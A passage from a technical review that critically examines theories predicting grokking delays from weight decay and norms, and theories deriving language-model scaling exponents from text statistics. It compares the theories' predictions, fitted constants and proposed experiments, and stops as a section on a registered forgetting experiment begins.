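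Their learning-rate sweep fits the prediction less well. The grokking step multiplied by the learning rate should stay roughly constant, but it rose from 1.7 to 10 as the learning rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. Truong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the grokking step against $1/\eta$. The line accounts for 92% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.92$), which they took as confirmation of inverse proportionality. But inverse proportionality requires a line through the origin, and theirs has an intercept of about −10,700 steps. At the largest learning rate, it puts grokking 5,400 steps before training begins.

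They also varied the modulus. Over 49 runs, the calculated delays had a correlation of 0.91 with the measured delays. Multiplying the predictions by a positive constant or adding a constant to them wouldn't change the correlation, so using it amounts to leaving two constants free. From the smallest modulus to the largest, the calculated delay fell from 1,679 steps to 1,004, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585.

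The adjusted times and the calculated delays both depend on $V_{\text{post}}$, which cannot be measured until the network has grokked. The formula can therefore explain a delay but not forecast it, and even the explanation may be partly circular. If the norm falls exponentially at a known rate, the time between any two moments can be calculated from the norm at each, whatever made the network generalize. The sooner the final norm is measured after the jump, the closer the formula comes to just calculating the elapsed time, and Truong and colleagues stopped training early once a network had grokked.

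They also propose a genuine forecast. They fit a curve to the norm over the first 100 steps after memorization and use the level at which it flattens out as an estimate of $V_{\text{post}}$. Over 60 seeds at a single setting, the forecasts were wrong by 34.6% on average, and 57 of them overestimated the delay. The delay varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 19%, so always guessing the average delay from earlier runs, without using the norm, would have been wrong by only about 15% on average.

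### Two constants frozen on one setting

In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, the same four researchers restore the factor of 2 and add a correction $\kappa$ for AdamW:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_*)}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}$$

They fitted both constants to ten runs with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a modulus of 97, and got a $\kappa$ of 0.252. They set $V_*$ to 2,501, the median squared norm at which test accuracy first reached 50%. A transformer with these settings has a $V_{\text{mem}}$ of about 11,800, so the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

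They then kept both constants fixed and applied the formula to 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The delays covered a 41-fold range, and the formula's mean error was 17.7%. Runs that differ only in their seed vary by about 20%, which alone would produce a mean error of about 16%, so a better formula could hardly have reduced the error further.

This is a fair test of two calibrated constants. Each forecast needs $V_{\text{mem}}$ from its own run, so it can't be made before training starts. But at the original setting a transformer memorizes after about 200 steps and groks after about 3,000, so the forecast still comes early. Replacing the frozen threshold with $V_{\text{post}}$, which is measured after grokking, made the predictions worse, with an error of 32.8% on the same runs.

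Most of the success comes from the product $\eta\lambda$. Across the nine settings in this test, the median step of grokking ranged from 1,400 to 45,550. Multiplying each median by the $\eta\lambda$ for that setting gives values between 2.8 and 4.9.

The improvement that the researchers suggest would make the norm matter even less. They found that $V_*$ differed between settings but stayed close to 19.5% of $V_{\text{mem}}$ in one-layer transformers, so they propose calibrating this fraction instead. The logarithm would then be the same in every run, and the formula would reduce to

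$$\text{delay} = \frac{C}{\eta\lambda}, \qquad C = \frac{\ln(1/0.195)}{2 \times 0.252} \approx 3.2$$

The norm has dropped out, and what remains is the formula with a frozen $C$ from the invented example.

The formula fails on smaller tasks. With a modulus of 53, networks took about 8,100 steps to grok, and the formula's predictions were off by 69.5% on average. The suggested improvement would not fix this, since it predicts about 3,200 steps for every modulus. The researchers also report an error of 18.0% after adding runs of a simpler network without attention, but four of the ten runs used to calibrate the formula had used that network, so the added runs do not test the formula on a new type of network.

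### Interfering with the norm

A formula can predict the delay well even if the falling norm doesn't cause grokking. To test whether it does, the researchers intervened at the moment of memorization, with three seeds for each condition. All three networks they left alone grokked. None grokked when they switched weight decay off, even after 30,000 steps, or when they left it on but rescaled the weights after every step to keep $V$ constant.

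These two interventions are nearly the same experiment. Weight decay shrinks all the weights by a common factor, and the rescaling enlarges them all by another, which cancels the decay. Both results show that these networks need weight decay to grok in the time available, but they don't show that grokking was delayed until the norm reached a particular value.

Another intervention does provide evidence about the threshold. The researchers multiplied all the weights by 0.9 at memorization, which cut $V$ by 19%. By the formula, this should shorten the delay by $\ln(1/0.81)/0.000504$, or about 420 steps. Instead, the median delay grew by 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 steps longer. The experiment used very few seeds (three), but the predicted reduction lies just outside the interval.

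The researchers reply that shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the direction of the weight vector unchanged. They add a second condition for grokking, that this vector must turn far enough from its direction at memorization. The networks that grokked had turned by about 47° at the transition, while the six that didn't grok stopped between about 10° and 13°.

They also derive a minimum angle $\alpha^*$ from three measured quantities. These are the typical change in the output scores needed to correct a wrong answer (about 800), the sensitivity of those scores to the weights (about 11), and the weight norm at memorization (about 109). Their derivation gives

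$$\sin\alpha^* = \frac{800}{2 \times 11 \times 109}$$

The paper reports the result as 0.73, which would mean 47°. The correct value is 0.33, or about 19°, which could still be a valid minimum but doesn't match the observed angle. Nobody adjusted a constant to fit, yet the derived number matched the known answer because of an error. A calibrated version does better. It combines the uncertain quantities into one constant, fitted at a modulus of 89, and gives 47.2° for a modulus of 97, where the measured angle was 47.8°.

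### A theory checked in its own model

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) offers an explanation for the delay that doesn't involve a threshold for the whole norm. It starts with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. If there are more weights than training examples, many changes to the weights leave every training answer unchanged, but some of them still affect the answers to unseen questions. The training loss doesn't change in these directions, so whatever the random starting weights contributed there makes the unseen answers worse until weight decay removes it.

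For gradient descent with momentum $\beta$ and a penalty on the squared weights, the leftover component shrinks from size $s$ to size $\varepsilon$ in about

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. Without momentum, this agrees with the formula for the norm, because the logarithm of a squared ratio is twice the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose that $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0001 and the component has to shrink to a twentieth of its size. This takes about 30,000 steps without momentum and 3,000 with $\beta = 0.9$, because momentum adds up the steady pull of the penalty over about ten steps. (Kim uses the version of momentum that leaves out the factor $1-\beta$ on the new gradient.) If the decay acts directly on the weights instead of passing through the momentum, as in AdamW, the tenfold saving disappears.

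Kim checked these results in a synthetic linear model, where every direction and rate has an exact formula, and they agreed with the simulation without any fitted constant. This tests only the algebra and the code, because the synthetic model has the same linear form, loss and optimizer that the derivation assumes. People who think that real networks grok for some other reason would expect the same agreement, so the Bayes factor between their view and Kim's is 1.

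Kim used modular addition to test whether the scaling holds in real networks. On logarithmic axes, the measured delay plotted against $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$ has a slope of 1.01, where exact proportionality would give 1. But the slope would be the same if every delay were five times as long as the theory implies, so it doesn't test the absolute length of the delay. Kim acknowledges that the theory keeps the features fixed and that this matters quantitatively in this experiment. The theory also doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, grokking without weight decay, or the abruptness of the jump in accuracy.

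A more precise intervention than shrinking all the weights is to multiply only the leftover component by a factor $c$, which leaves every training answer unchanged. The delay should then grow by $(1-\beta)\ln c/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. In the example with momentum, doubling the component should add about 690 steps. Kim confirmed this effect in the synthetic model. If a real network did not show it, that would be evidence against the theory, even if the network's delays scaled correctly.

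### One scaling, several mechanisms

Kim's linear model learns no new features, yet it has the $1/(\eta\lambda)$ delay that people had associated with networks that learn them. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that this timing alone cannot distinguish feature learning from fixed features. They cite a proof that linear regression with weight decay can also grok, with a delay that can be calculated from the training settings.

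Weight decay has a timescale of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, so the duration of any process that has to wait for decay scales the same way. If two hypotheses give this scaling the same probability, confirming it gives a Bayes factor of 1, however many settings the experiment covers. The dependence on the learning rate is even less informative. With small steps, plain gradient descent follows nearly the same path at any learning rate, so halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps that almost any slow process takes.

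Pracher and colleagues think that the features do change, and their theory describes how. They track the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on another. If the features are fixed, so is the kernel. They consider networks trained with squared loss and a penalty on the weights. These networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^D$.

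In such a network, weight decay stops the fit from becoming perfect. For a pattern in the answers on which the kernel has strength $\Lambda$, the fraction of the pattern still missing after the fast initial fit is

$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda + D\lambda}$$

(with $\lambda$ in suitably scaled units). If $D$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the network misses about 2% of a pattern with strength 1 but half of a pattern with strength 0.02. The missing part is therefore largest for patterns that the current features represent badly. This remaining error then changes the kernel. For a Fourier pattern that belongs to the right answer in modular addition, the theory gives

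$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda + 2\lambda} - \Lambda\right)$$

$y$ is the size of the pattern in the correct answers, and $a$ measures how strongly the error drives the kernel. The factor of $2\lambda$ in front makes the growth slow and produces the $1/(\eta\lambda)$ scaling. The network generalizes when $\Lambda$ reaches a threshold, a single moment that represents the many separate moments when individual test answers become right. Pracher and colleagues assume that $a$ is positive and roughly constant, but homogeneity alone doesn't guarantee either.

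The growth stops at $\Lambda = -\lambda + \sqrt{\lambda^2 + ay}$. This limit falls as the decay gets stronger. Above a critical decay, it is below the threshold for generalization, so the network can memorize but never generalize. For example, if $ay$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the critical value of $\lambda$ is 0.75. Just below the critical value, the delay should grow faster than the simple scaling implies.

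Pracher and colleagues trained networks without attention on an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, and transformers on a 42 by 45 grid. Both showed the inverse scaling and similar regions of success and failure, although the transformer is not homogeneous. By their own argument, the scaling can't be evidence that feature learning matters. Their kernel measurements are better evidence. In the networks without attention, the Fourier structure kept developing in the kernel after training accuracy had levelled off, which can't happen in a model with fixed features, regardless of when it groks.

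The result agrees with Chou and colleagues' finding that representations improve before test accuracy jumps. It casts doubt on the angle calculation in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, which assumes that the features have already formed at memorization and that the network is roughly linear from then on. The paper's upper bound on the error of this linear approximation is 1,450, while the score change to be calculated is only 800.

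The changing kernel might still be a side effect. Pracher and colleagues mention earlier work in which the kernel moved substantially before the changes that tracked generalization more closely. Under their theory, strengthening the kernel's Fourier pattern at the start of the slow phase should shorten the delay, because the kernel would reach the threshold sooner. But fixed features that suited the task better would probably also shorten the delay, so only the size of the effect could separate the two explanations. Freezing the kernel at memorization would be a more decisive test, because if the network still grokked at the usual time, feature learning could not explain the delay.

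### Delays without weight decay

In all these formulas, the delay becomes infinite as weight decay approaches zero. Kumar and colleagues' network grokked without any decay, so at least one other slow process must exist. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses one in a model simple enough to solve. Each input has one core feature, which always gives the right label but has a small size $\varepsilon$, and many nuisance features, which are pure noise. The model quickly uses the noise to fit most of the training labels. It learns the core feature slowly, because the weight on that feature is a product of two weights and grows in proportion to its current size.

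Let $\theta$ be the contribution of the core feature to the output, which should reach 1. After the fast phase,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx 2\varepsilon q\,\theta(1-\theta) - 2\lambda\theta$$

where $q$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the noise can't fit. With 400 examples and 360 nuisance features, $q$ is about 0.1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and there is no weight decay, $\theta$ takes about 3,400 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.9. Halving the signal doubles the delay.

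In simulations without weight decay, test accuracy reached 95% at about the calculated time. As with Kim's synthetic model, these simulations test the theory only on the model it assumes. They show that grokking doesn't require weight decay, but not that real networks grok in this way.

Weight decay has the opposite effect in this model. It slows the growth of $\theta$ and lowers its final value to $1 - \lambda/(\varepsilon q)$. In the example, a decay of 0.001 lowers that value to zero, so the model never learns the core feature. Varying the weight decay therefore distinguishes this mechanism from the ones driven by decay, but not those from one another.

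| What the network waits for | Effect of halving weight decay | Kernel after memorizing | With no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm to reach a threshold | Delay about doubles | No prediction | Never groks |
| Decay to remove a leftover component | Delay about doubles | Stays fixed | Outside the theory |
| Remaining error to strengthen features | Delay about doubles, well below the critical decay | Keeps changing | Outside the theory |
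| A weak signal to grow | Delay gets shorter | Changes as the core weight grows | Can grok |

Real networks belong in different rows. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, stronger weight decay made grokking happen earlier and no run grokked without it, as a mechanism driven by decay requires. Of these four mechanisms, only the slow growth of a weak signal could account for Kumar and colleagues' network.

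## Predicting scaling exponents from the statistics of text

The formulas for grokking predict when one small network will suddenly improve, but improvement across language models of different sizes is much smoother. A scaling law describes how a model's final loss falls with more training data, weights or computation. The loss usually falls as a power of each quantity, and that power is the scaling exponent. Simon, Kunin and colleagues regard deriving these exponents as the decisive test for theories of scaling. In 2026, two research groups proposed exponents for language models that they had derived rather than fitted to loss curves, but the two groups' values disagree.

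### What the exponent measures

For training data, the scaling law is

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and predicts. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, and the coefficient $B$ sets its size, while the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as $D$ grows.

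Small differences in the exponent $\alpha$ have a large effect on how much data is needed. Halving the reducible loss takes 8 times as much data if $\alpha$ is 1/3, 42 times as much if it is 0.185, and nearly 140 times as much if it is 0.141.

For years researchers found exponents by training a series of models and fitting a curve to their final losses, which was enough to forecast the loss of a larger model. Theorists had derived exponents for simpler systems, such as models with fixed features or networks trained on artificial data with a known structure. But language models learn their own features, and real text doesn't come with a known structure.

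### From word statistics to a slope

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the data exponent from two properties of the text. Its main idea is that more data lets a model use words further back.

They begin with how strongly a token depends on another token $n$ places earlier. For every pair of tokens, they compare how often the two occur $n$ places apart with how often they would do so by chance. The differences form a large table, the covariance matrix $C(n)$, and its largest singular value measures the strongest pattern in it. This strength falls with distance roughly as

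$$\lVert C(n)\rVert \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A model sees only a sample of the language. Frequencies estimated from $P$ tokens have random errors of order $P^{-1/2}$, just as an opinion poll becomes more accurate with the square root of the number of people asked. The model can detect a pattern only if it is stronger than this noise, so the greatest usable distance $n^*$ satisfies

$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto P^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

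The other property is how much the extra context helps. Let $H_n$ be the uncertainty about the next token that remains for an ideal reader who knows the previous $n$ tokens. It falls towards a limit $H_\infty$ as $n$ grows, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it does so as a power:

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

If the model makes good use of everything within the distance $n^*$, its loss is about $H_{n^*}$. Substituting for $n^*$ gives

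$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.88 and $\gamma$ is 0.325, a model needs $2^{1.76}$, or 3.4, times as much text to double the usable distance. Doubling that distance reduces its reducible loss by about 20%.

### The predicted and measured exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They obtained $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for $\gamma$ because most long passages occur only once, so they used trained language models instead. A model's average loss on a token after $n$ earlier ones can't be lower than $H_n$, and it approaches $H_n$ as the training data grow.

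They then trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, tuning the training settings for each amount. To measure the exponent, they fitted a straight line to the lowest loss at each amount on logarithmic axes, starting with the five smallest amounts and adding the others one at a time. In the table, the measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals, while the errors on the predictions are single standard errors.

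| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured from 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured from 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured from 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | (only 8 points) |

All the measured ranges overlap the predictions. If a rival theory allowed any exponent from 0 to 0.5, the earlier formula $W/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ would give a Bayes factor of at most about 15 for the TinyStories prediction and 8 for WikiText. Almost all the uncertainty in both predictions comes from $\beta$.

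The table is weaker evidence for the claim that different texts have different exponents. With five points, the measured ranges for the two texts are clearly separate. As more points are added, the TinyStories exponent drifts down and the WikiText exponent drifts up, until the ranges overlap. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail at large $P$, when the usable distance approaches the model's maximum context length. That may explain the drift on TinyStories, but it can't explain the rise on WikiText. The predictions don't firmly separate the texts either, since they differ by 0.044 with a combined standard error of 0.028.

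### Many curves from two numbers

Cagnetta and colleagues also split the loss into n-gram losses, each the loss on a token after exactly $n$ earlier ones. Each n-gram loss has its own learning curve, because a model needs more data to use more distant tokens. The theory makes the stricter prediction that dividing the amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ and multiplying the loss by $n^\gamma$ will make all the curves coincide.

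On TinyStories, for example, the curve for $n = 16$ should need 11.5 times as much data as the curve for $n = 4$ to reach the same stage, and its loss should then be 36% lower. These predictions test $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately, whereas the slope of the total loss depends only on their ratio. If both were half as large, the predicted slope would still be 0.185, but the curve for $n = 16$ would need only 3.4 times as much data.

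The curves for the GPT-2-style networks collapsed onto one another on both texts. The collapse became worse when Cagnetta and colleagues changed $\beta$ by more than its standard error, or moved $\gamma$ outside a range of 0.31 to 0.34 on TinyStories and 0.23 to 0.30 on WikiText. They judged the collapse by eye, without a numerical measure.

A LLaMA-style network trained on TinyStories was an exception. Its curves collapsed best with $\beta$ at about 0.65, nearly four standard errors below the measured 0.88. The formula gives an exponent of 0.25 when $\beta$ is 0.65, but the network's total loss still agreed with 0.185, the exponent predicted from the measured $\beta$. Cagnetta and colleagues say the discrepancy does not affect their main conclusion and leave it for later work. But $\beta$ is supposed to be a property of the text, so the same value should fit both the collapse and the slope.

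### Are there really no free parameters?

Cagnetta and colleagues describe their formula as having no free parameters, but this applies only to the slope. The formula doesn't give the height of the loss curve, so anyone who plots the predicted line has to choose its height.

A more serious worry is that $\gamma$ comes from trained language models of the same kind as those whose losses it predicts. For TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues measure $\gamma$ on the GPT-2-style network with a context of 128 tokens and the most training data. That network's total loss is also a point on a learning curve, and it is the average of the n-gram losses used to find $\gamma$. The predicted exponent is still not fitted to the learning curve, because $\gamma$ describes how one network's loss changes with context length, while the exponent describes how loss changes between networks trained on different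 amounts of data. Deriving the exponent from $\gamma$ also requires $\beta$ and the theory.

They respond that $\gamma$ is a property of the text, not of the network. The n-gram losses of several kinds of transformer converged to the same curve as the data grew. So did those of Mamba, which has a different architecture, and infini-gram, which predicts by counting matching passages. Infini-gram is the most convincing check because it doesn't learn by gradient descent. This evidence makes it fair to call $\gamma$ a measured input, although a replication could avoid the problem by measuring $\gamma$ only with models whose losses are not used in the learning curves.

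Cagnetta and colleagues chose the ranges over which they fitted $\gamma$ and $\beta$. On TinyStories, they fitted $\gamma$ over contexts of 1 to 16 tokens and $\beta$ over distances of 1 to 200. On WikiText, the correlations fall at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. They fitted $\beta$ only over the shorter distances, because their models had too little data to use the longer ones, and they disregarded a bump near 10 tokens. They fitted $\gamma$ for WikiText to just three points, which leave almost nothing from which to estimate an error, so they calculated the error from four. They give sensible reasons for all of these choices, but they don't report how the predicted exponent changes when $\beta$ is fitted over other ranges.

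### The assumption of fast learning

The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its usable distance well. If the loss from poor use of those tokens falls as $P^{-\delta}$, the exponent for the total loss is the smaller of $\delta$ and $\gamma/(2\beta)$. The statistics of the text alone determine this exponent only when $\delta$ is larger than $\gamma/(2\beta)$.

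Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods (which have fixed features) and n-gram models. This is because the number of possible contexts grows enormously with their length, and these methods can't learn so many cases quickly. To show that transformers can, they examined a GPT-2-style network's n-gram losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They used only runs with at least ten times the data needed to detect the relevant correlations, so further improvement had to come from better use of the same tokens. In every case the loss fell towards its limit faster than $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

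This is useful evidence, but the comparison is uneven. To measure $\delta$, they fitted the limit of each curve and subtracted it. They describe no such subtraction for $\gamma$ or for the total loss, and skipping it makes an exponent look smaller.

The assumption also makes the theory harder to refute. If a new kind of network had an exponent below $\gamma/(2\beta)$, a defender could say that it learned too slowly within the usable distance. An exponent above $\gamma/(2\beta)$ would be a bigger problem for the theory, but Cagnetta and colleagues allow for that too. They report that convolutional networks can exceed the limit on artificial hierarchical data, and suggest that an undiscovered class of architectures might do the same on language. To make the formula falsifiable, they would have to say which architectures it covers before anyone trains them, or measure $\delta$ first.

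### The measured exponent can be wrong too

On logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line, so it is tempting to draw a line through the losses and call its slope the exponent. But the irreducible loss bends the curve. The slope at any point has the size

$$\alpha \times \frac{L - E}{L}$$

If half of the loss is irreducible, an exponent of 1/3 appears as a slope of 1/6 on a log-log plot of the total loss. As the loss falls, the irreducible share grows and the slope flattens further.

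Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. In their fits to six models from the Pythia suite, leaving it out changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

Including the irreducible loss $E$ adds another fitted constant, and a small error in it can substantially change the estimated exponent. Suppose the reducible loss falls from 1 to 0.1 while the data increase a thousandfold, so the true exponent is 1/3. If the estimate of $E$ is too low by 0.05, the reducible loss appears to fall from 1.05 to 0.15, which gives an exponent of 0.28. If the estimate is too high by 0.05, the exponent comes out at 0.43.

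Cagnetta and colleagues' test can still be valid despite omitting the limit, because the omission affects both the predicted and the measured exponent. Their theory says that the total loss is $H_{n^*}$. If the data grow by 1%, $n^*$ grows by $1/(2\beta)$%, so the slope of the total loss is the slope of $H_n$ divided by $2\beta$, with or without the limit. But the two slopes have to be measured over the same distances, and on WikiText $\gamma$ comes from only the first three points of the curve. The agreement therefore shows that the slopes match over a limited range, but does not establish the exponent for very large amounts of data.

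In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive a data exponent from how common different patterns are. They assume that the $k$th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$ and that a model learns a pattern once it has seen it. After $D$ examples, the model has learned roughly the first $D^{1/a}$ patterns. The remaining patterns have a total frequency proportional to $D^{-(a-1)/a}$, so the exponent is $(a-1)/a$.

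They tested this by training a small network to reproduce 1,000 artificial tokens. They chose $a$, so the prediction depends only on a known value.

| $a$ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 | +0.009 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 | +0.007 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 | +0.018 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 | +0.016 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 | +0.026 |

Zou and colleagues emphasize that the average error is only about 0.015. But all five measured exponents are larger than predicted. If errors in either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be only 1 in 32. The gap also tends to grow with $a$. The theory seems to leave out something that makes the loss fall slightly faster.

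The limited vocabulary does not seem to explain the trend in the gap. The derivation assumes an endless supply of rarer patterns, so a limited vocabulary should matter most when $a$ is 1.3, where even the rarest token appears about 3.6 times in the largest dataset and the network has few new patterns left to find. But the gap is largest when $a$ is 2.1, where the rarest token will probably not appear at all. Zou and colleagues give no error estimates for the measured exponents, so it is hard to say how much of the trend is real.

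They treat another quantity in the same way, a constant in their theory for how strongly training favours common patterns. Their derivation requires this constant to be at least 2, but the values they infer from the compute curves range from 1.65 at the smallest $a$ to 2.49 at the two largest. They report a mean of about 2.2 and call the constant consistent.

### Exponents that don't depend on the data

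Cagnetta et al. and Zou et al. both trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the data, but Barkeshli et al. found scaling laws in data that had no power laws. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by random links, where neither the links nor the walks followed a power law. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. A power law in the loss therefore does not by itself prove that the data contain one. This result is compatible with Cagnetta et al.'s formula, which applies to text in which distant words help predict the next one. In a random walk, only the current point helps predict the next, so a model gains nothing by looking further back.

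Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go much further. They propose that general features of language models fix the exponents, while the data and the details of the architecture change only the coefficients. Their formula is

$$L = E + c_1\,\tau^{-1/3} + c_2\,m^{-1} + c_3\,\ell^{-1}$$

where $m$ is the model's width, $\ell$ is its number of layers, and $\tau$ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. They fit the irreducible loss $E$ and the three coefficients, but not the powers.

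The 1/3 comes from *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), which attributes it to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When the correct distribution is peaked, so that a few tokens have nearly all the probability, the gradient shrinks as the model approaches it. With an exponent of 1/3, each time this part of the loss halves, further improvement becomes 16 times slower. The inverse dependence on width arises because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. The inverse dependence on depth comes from layers that make similar corrections and average out one another's errors.

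Large models usually train on each piece of text only once. Every step then uses new text, so the amount of data grows roughly in proportion to $\tau$. Liu and Gore conclude from this that the data exponent is also 1/3.

They support this with data from three families of models. They measured the losses of Pythia models at saved checkpoints and used existing data for the other two families. When they let the exponents vary, four Pythia models gave time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. The data exponent was 0.34 ± 0.01 for Chinchilla, a series of models from 2022, and 0.349 ± 0.009 for a newer series called Farseer. These are close to the predicted 1/3, but Farseer's exponent for model size was 0.30 ± 0.01, about three standard errors below the prediction.

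Some of this agreement depends on which runs they kept. They left out 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs as undertrained. They chose these numbers by trying several cutoffs and keeping the one that gave the smallest standard errors in a fit with the exponents fixed at their predicted values. Those errors shrink when the remaining runs fit the formula well, so the procedure favours the hypothesis being tested. They have a reason to exclude undertrained runs, since the law should hold only late in training, but a cutoff chosen without the formula would make the test fairer.

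The Chinchilla exponent also depends on how the data are analyzed. The original study reported 0.28, and a later replication got 0.37. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size and, after removing two outliers, found a mean exponent of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.085. Liu and Gore's error of 0.01 covers only the uncertainty within their own formula.

Barkeshli and colleagues' other experiments are hard for both theories to explain. They trained two-layer transformers on real text, on text generated by small transformers, and on text in which each token depended only on the one before. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 in every case, so it hardly depended on the complexity of the text, but it also wasn't the 1/3 that Liu and Gore's theory predicts. The exponent for model size did change, from about 1 for the simplest text to about 0.5 for real text. Liu and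 Gore could reply that such small models never make predictions as peaked as their theory requires. But they would need to say in advance how peaked the predictions have to be, or they could use the same reply to explain away any exponent other than 1/3.

### Do the two theories describe the same training?

Liu and Gore suggest that each theory may be right about a different stage of training. Early in training, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and the exponents depend on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the exponent becomes 1/3. They say that Cagnetta and colleagues' values of 0.14 to 0.19 agree with early training.

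But Cagnetta and colleagues trained on limited amounts of text without stopping their runs early. They tried 8 to 20 passes through the text for the GPT-2-style networks and kept the settings with the lowest loss on unseen text. The amount of text, not the number of steps, limited these models. Liu and Gore's evidence comes from much larger runs, in which data and steps increase together. The existing experiments therefore cover mostly different conditions.

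The irreducible loss could account for some of the difference in values. Liu and Gore subtract it, while Cagnetta and colleagues measure the slope of the whole loss. If a little over half of the loss were reducible, an exponent of 1/3 would be measured as 0.185. But this can't hold over a wide range of data, because the slope would keep changing. If two-thirds of the loss were reducible at the start, a thousandfold increase in data would reduce the slope from 0.22 to 0.06.

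The order of the proposed stages is also a problem. If each process simply added a term to the loss, one term would fall as $D^{-1/3}$ and the other as, say, $D^{-0.185}$. The second term would shrink more slowly and so dominate late in training, but Liu and Gore put the smaller exponents early. For their account to work, the limit that Cagnetta and colleagues describe has to stop mattering as the data grow, and nothing in Cagnetta and colleagues' formula makes that happen until the model runs out of context length.

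So the theories conflict about very large runs if Cagnetta and colleagues' formula still applies at that scale. They tested it only up to usable distances of a few tens of tokens and don't claim to know whether it holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

### Runs on which they would disagree

Researchers could distinguish between the theories by varying the amount of text and the number of training steps independently. We take $\gamma/(2\beta)$ to be 0.185 in the last two rows of the table.

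| Change | If text statistics set the exponent | If the exponent is always 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Use two texts with $\gamma/(2\beta)$ of 0.12 and 0.24 | Exponents of 0.12 and 0.24 | Exponent of 1/3 for both |
| Take eight times as many steps by repeating the same text | No gain once the number of passes is at its best | The part of the loss that depends on $\tau$ halves |
| Use eight times as much text in the same number of steps, with larger batches | Reducible loss falls by about a third | Little change |

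For the first comparison, researchers could use artificial text in which they set $\gamma$ and $\beta$ separately. The models would have to be large enough not to limit the loss, and the context long enough not to cut off the usable distance. Training would also have to continue until the predictions were peaked, by a measure chosen beforehand. Otherwise, Liu and Gore could attribute an exponent of 0.12 to training that was still in its early stage.

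Repeating text carries a similar risk. Liu and Gore expect more steps to help only once the text is large and varied enough, but they don't say how large that is. If the loss stopped falling, they could say the text was too small. The comparison with larger batches avoids this problem because every run uses new text. However, larger batches also make the gradients less noisy, which might improve the loss a little by itself.

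A test that needs less compute could use existing models. Pythia's checkpoints are public, and its training curves are part of Liu and Gore's evidence for 1/3. Researchers could measure $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the Pile, the collection of text on which Pythia trained, and calculate the exponent from Cagnetta and colleagues' formula. If that exponent were near 0.15 after subtracting the irreducible loss, it would be far below the measured 0.31 to 0.37. The researchers would have to decide how to estimate the irreducible loss before making the comparison.

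## A registered experiment on which rules a language model keeps

A language model can lose a particular ability while its average loss keeps falling, so a scaling law can predict the loss correctly without predicting that change. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Juliana Li and Diya Sreedhar describe a small model that learned which pronoun goes with a girl's name and then lost the rule in the same run. The loss curve did not show the change. They registered about forty predictions about this and similar cases of forgetting, and published the outcome of each.

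### How the rule appears and disappears

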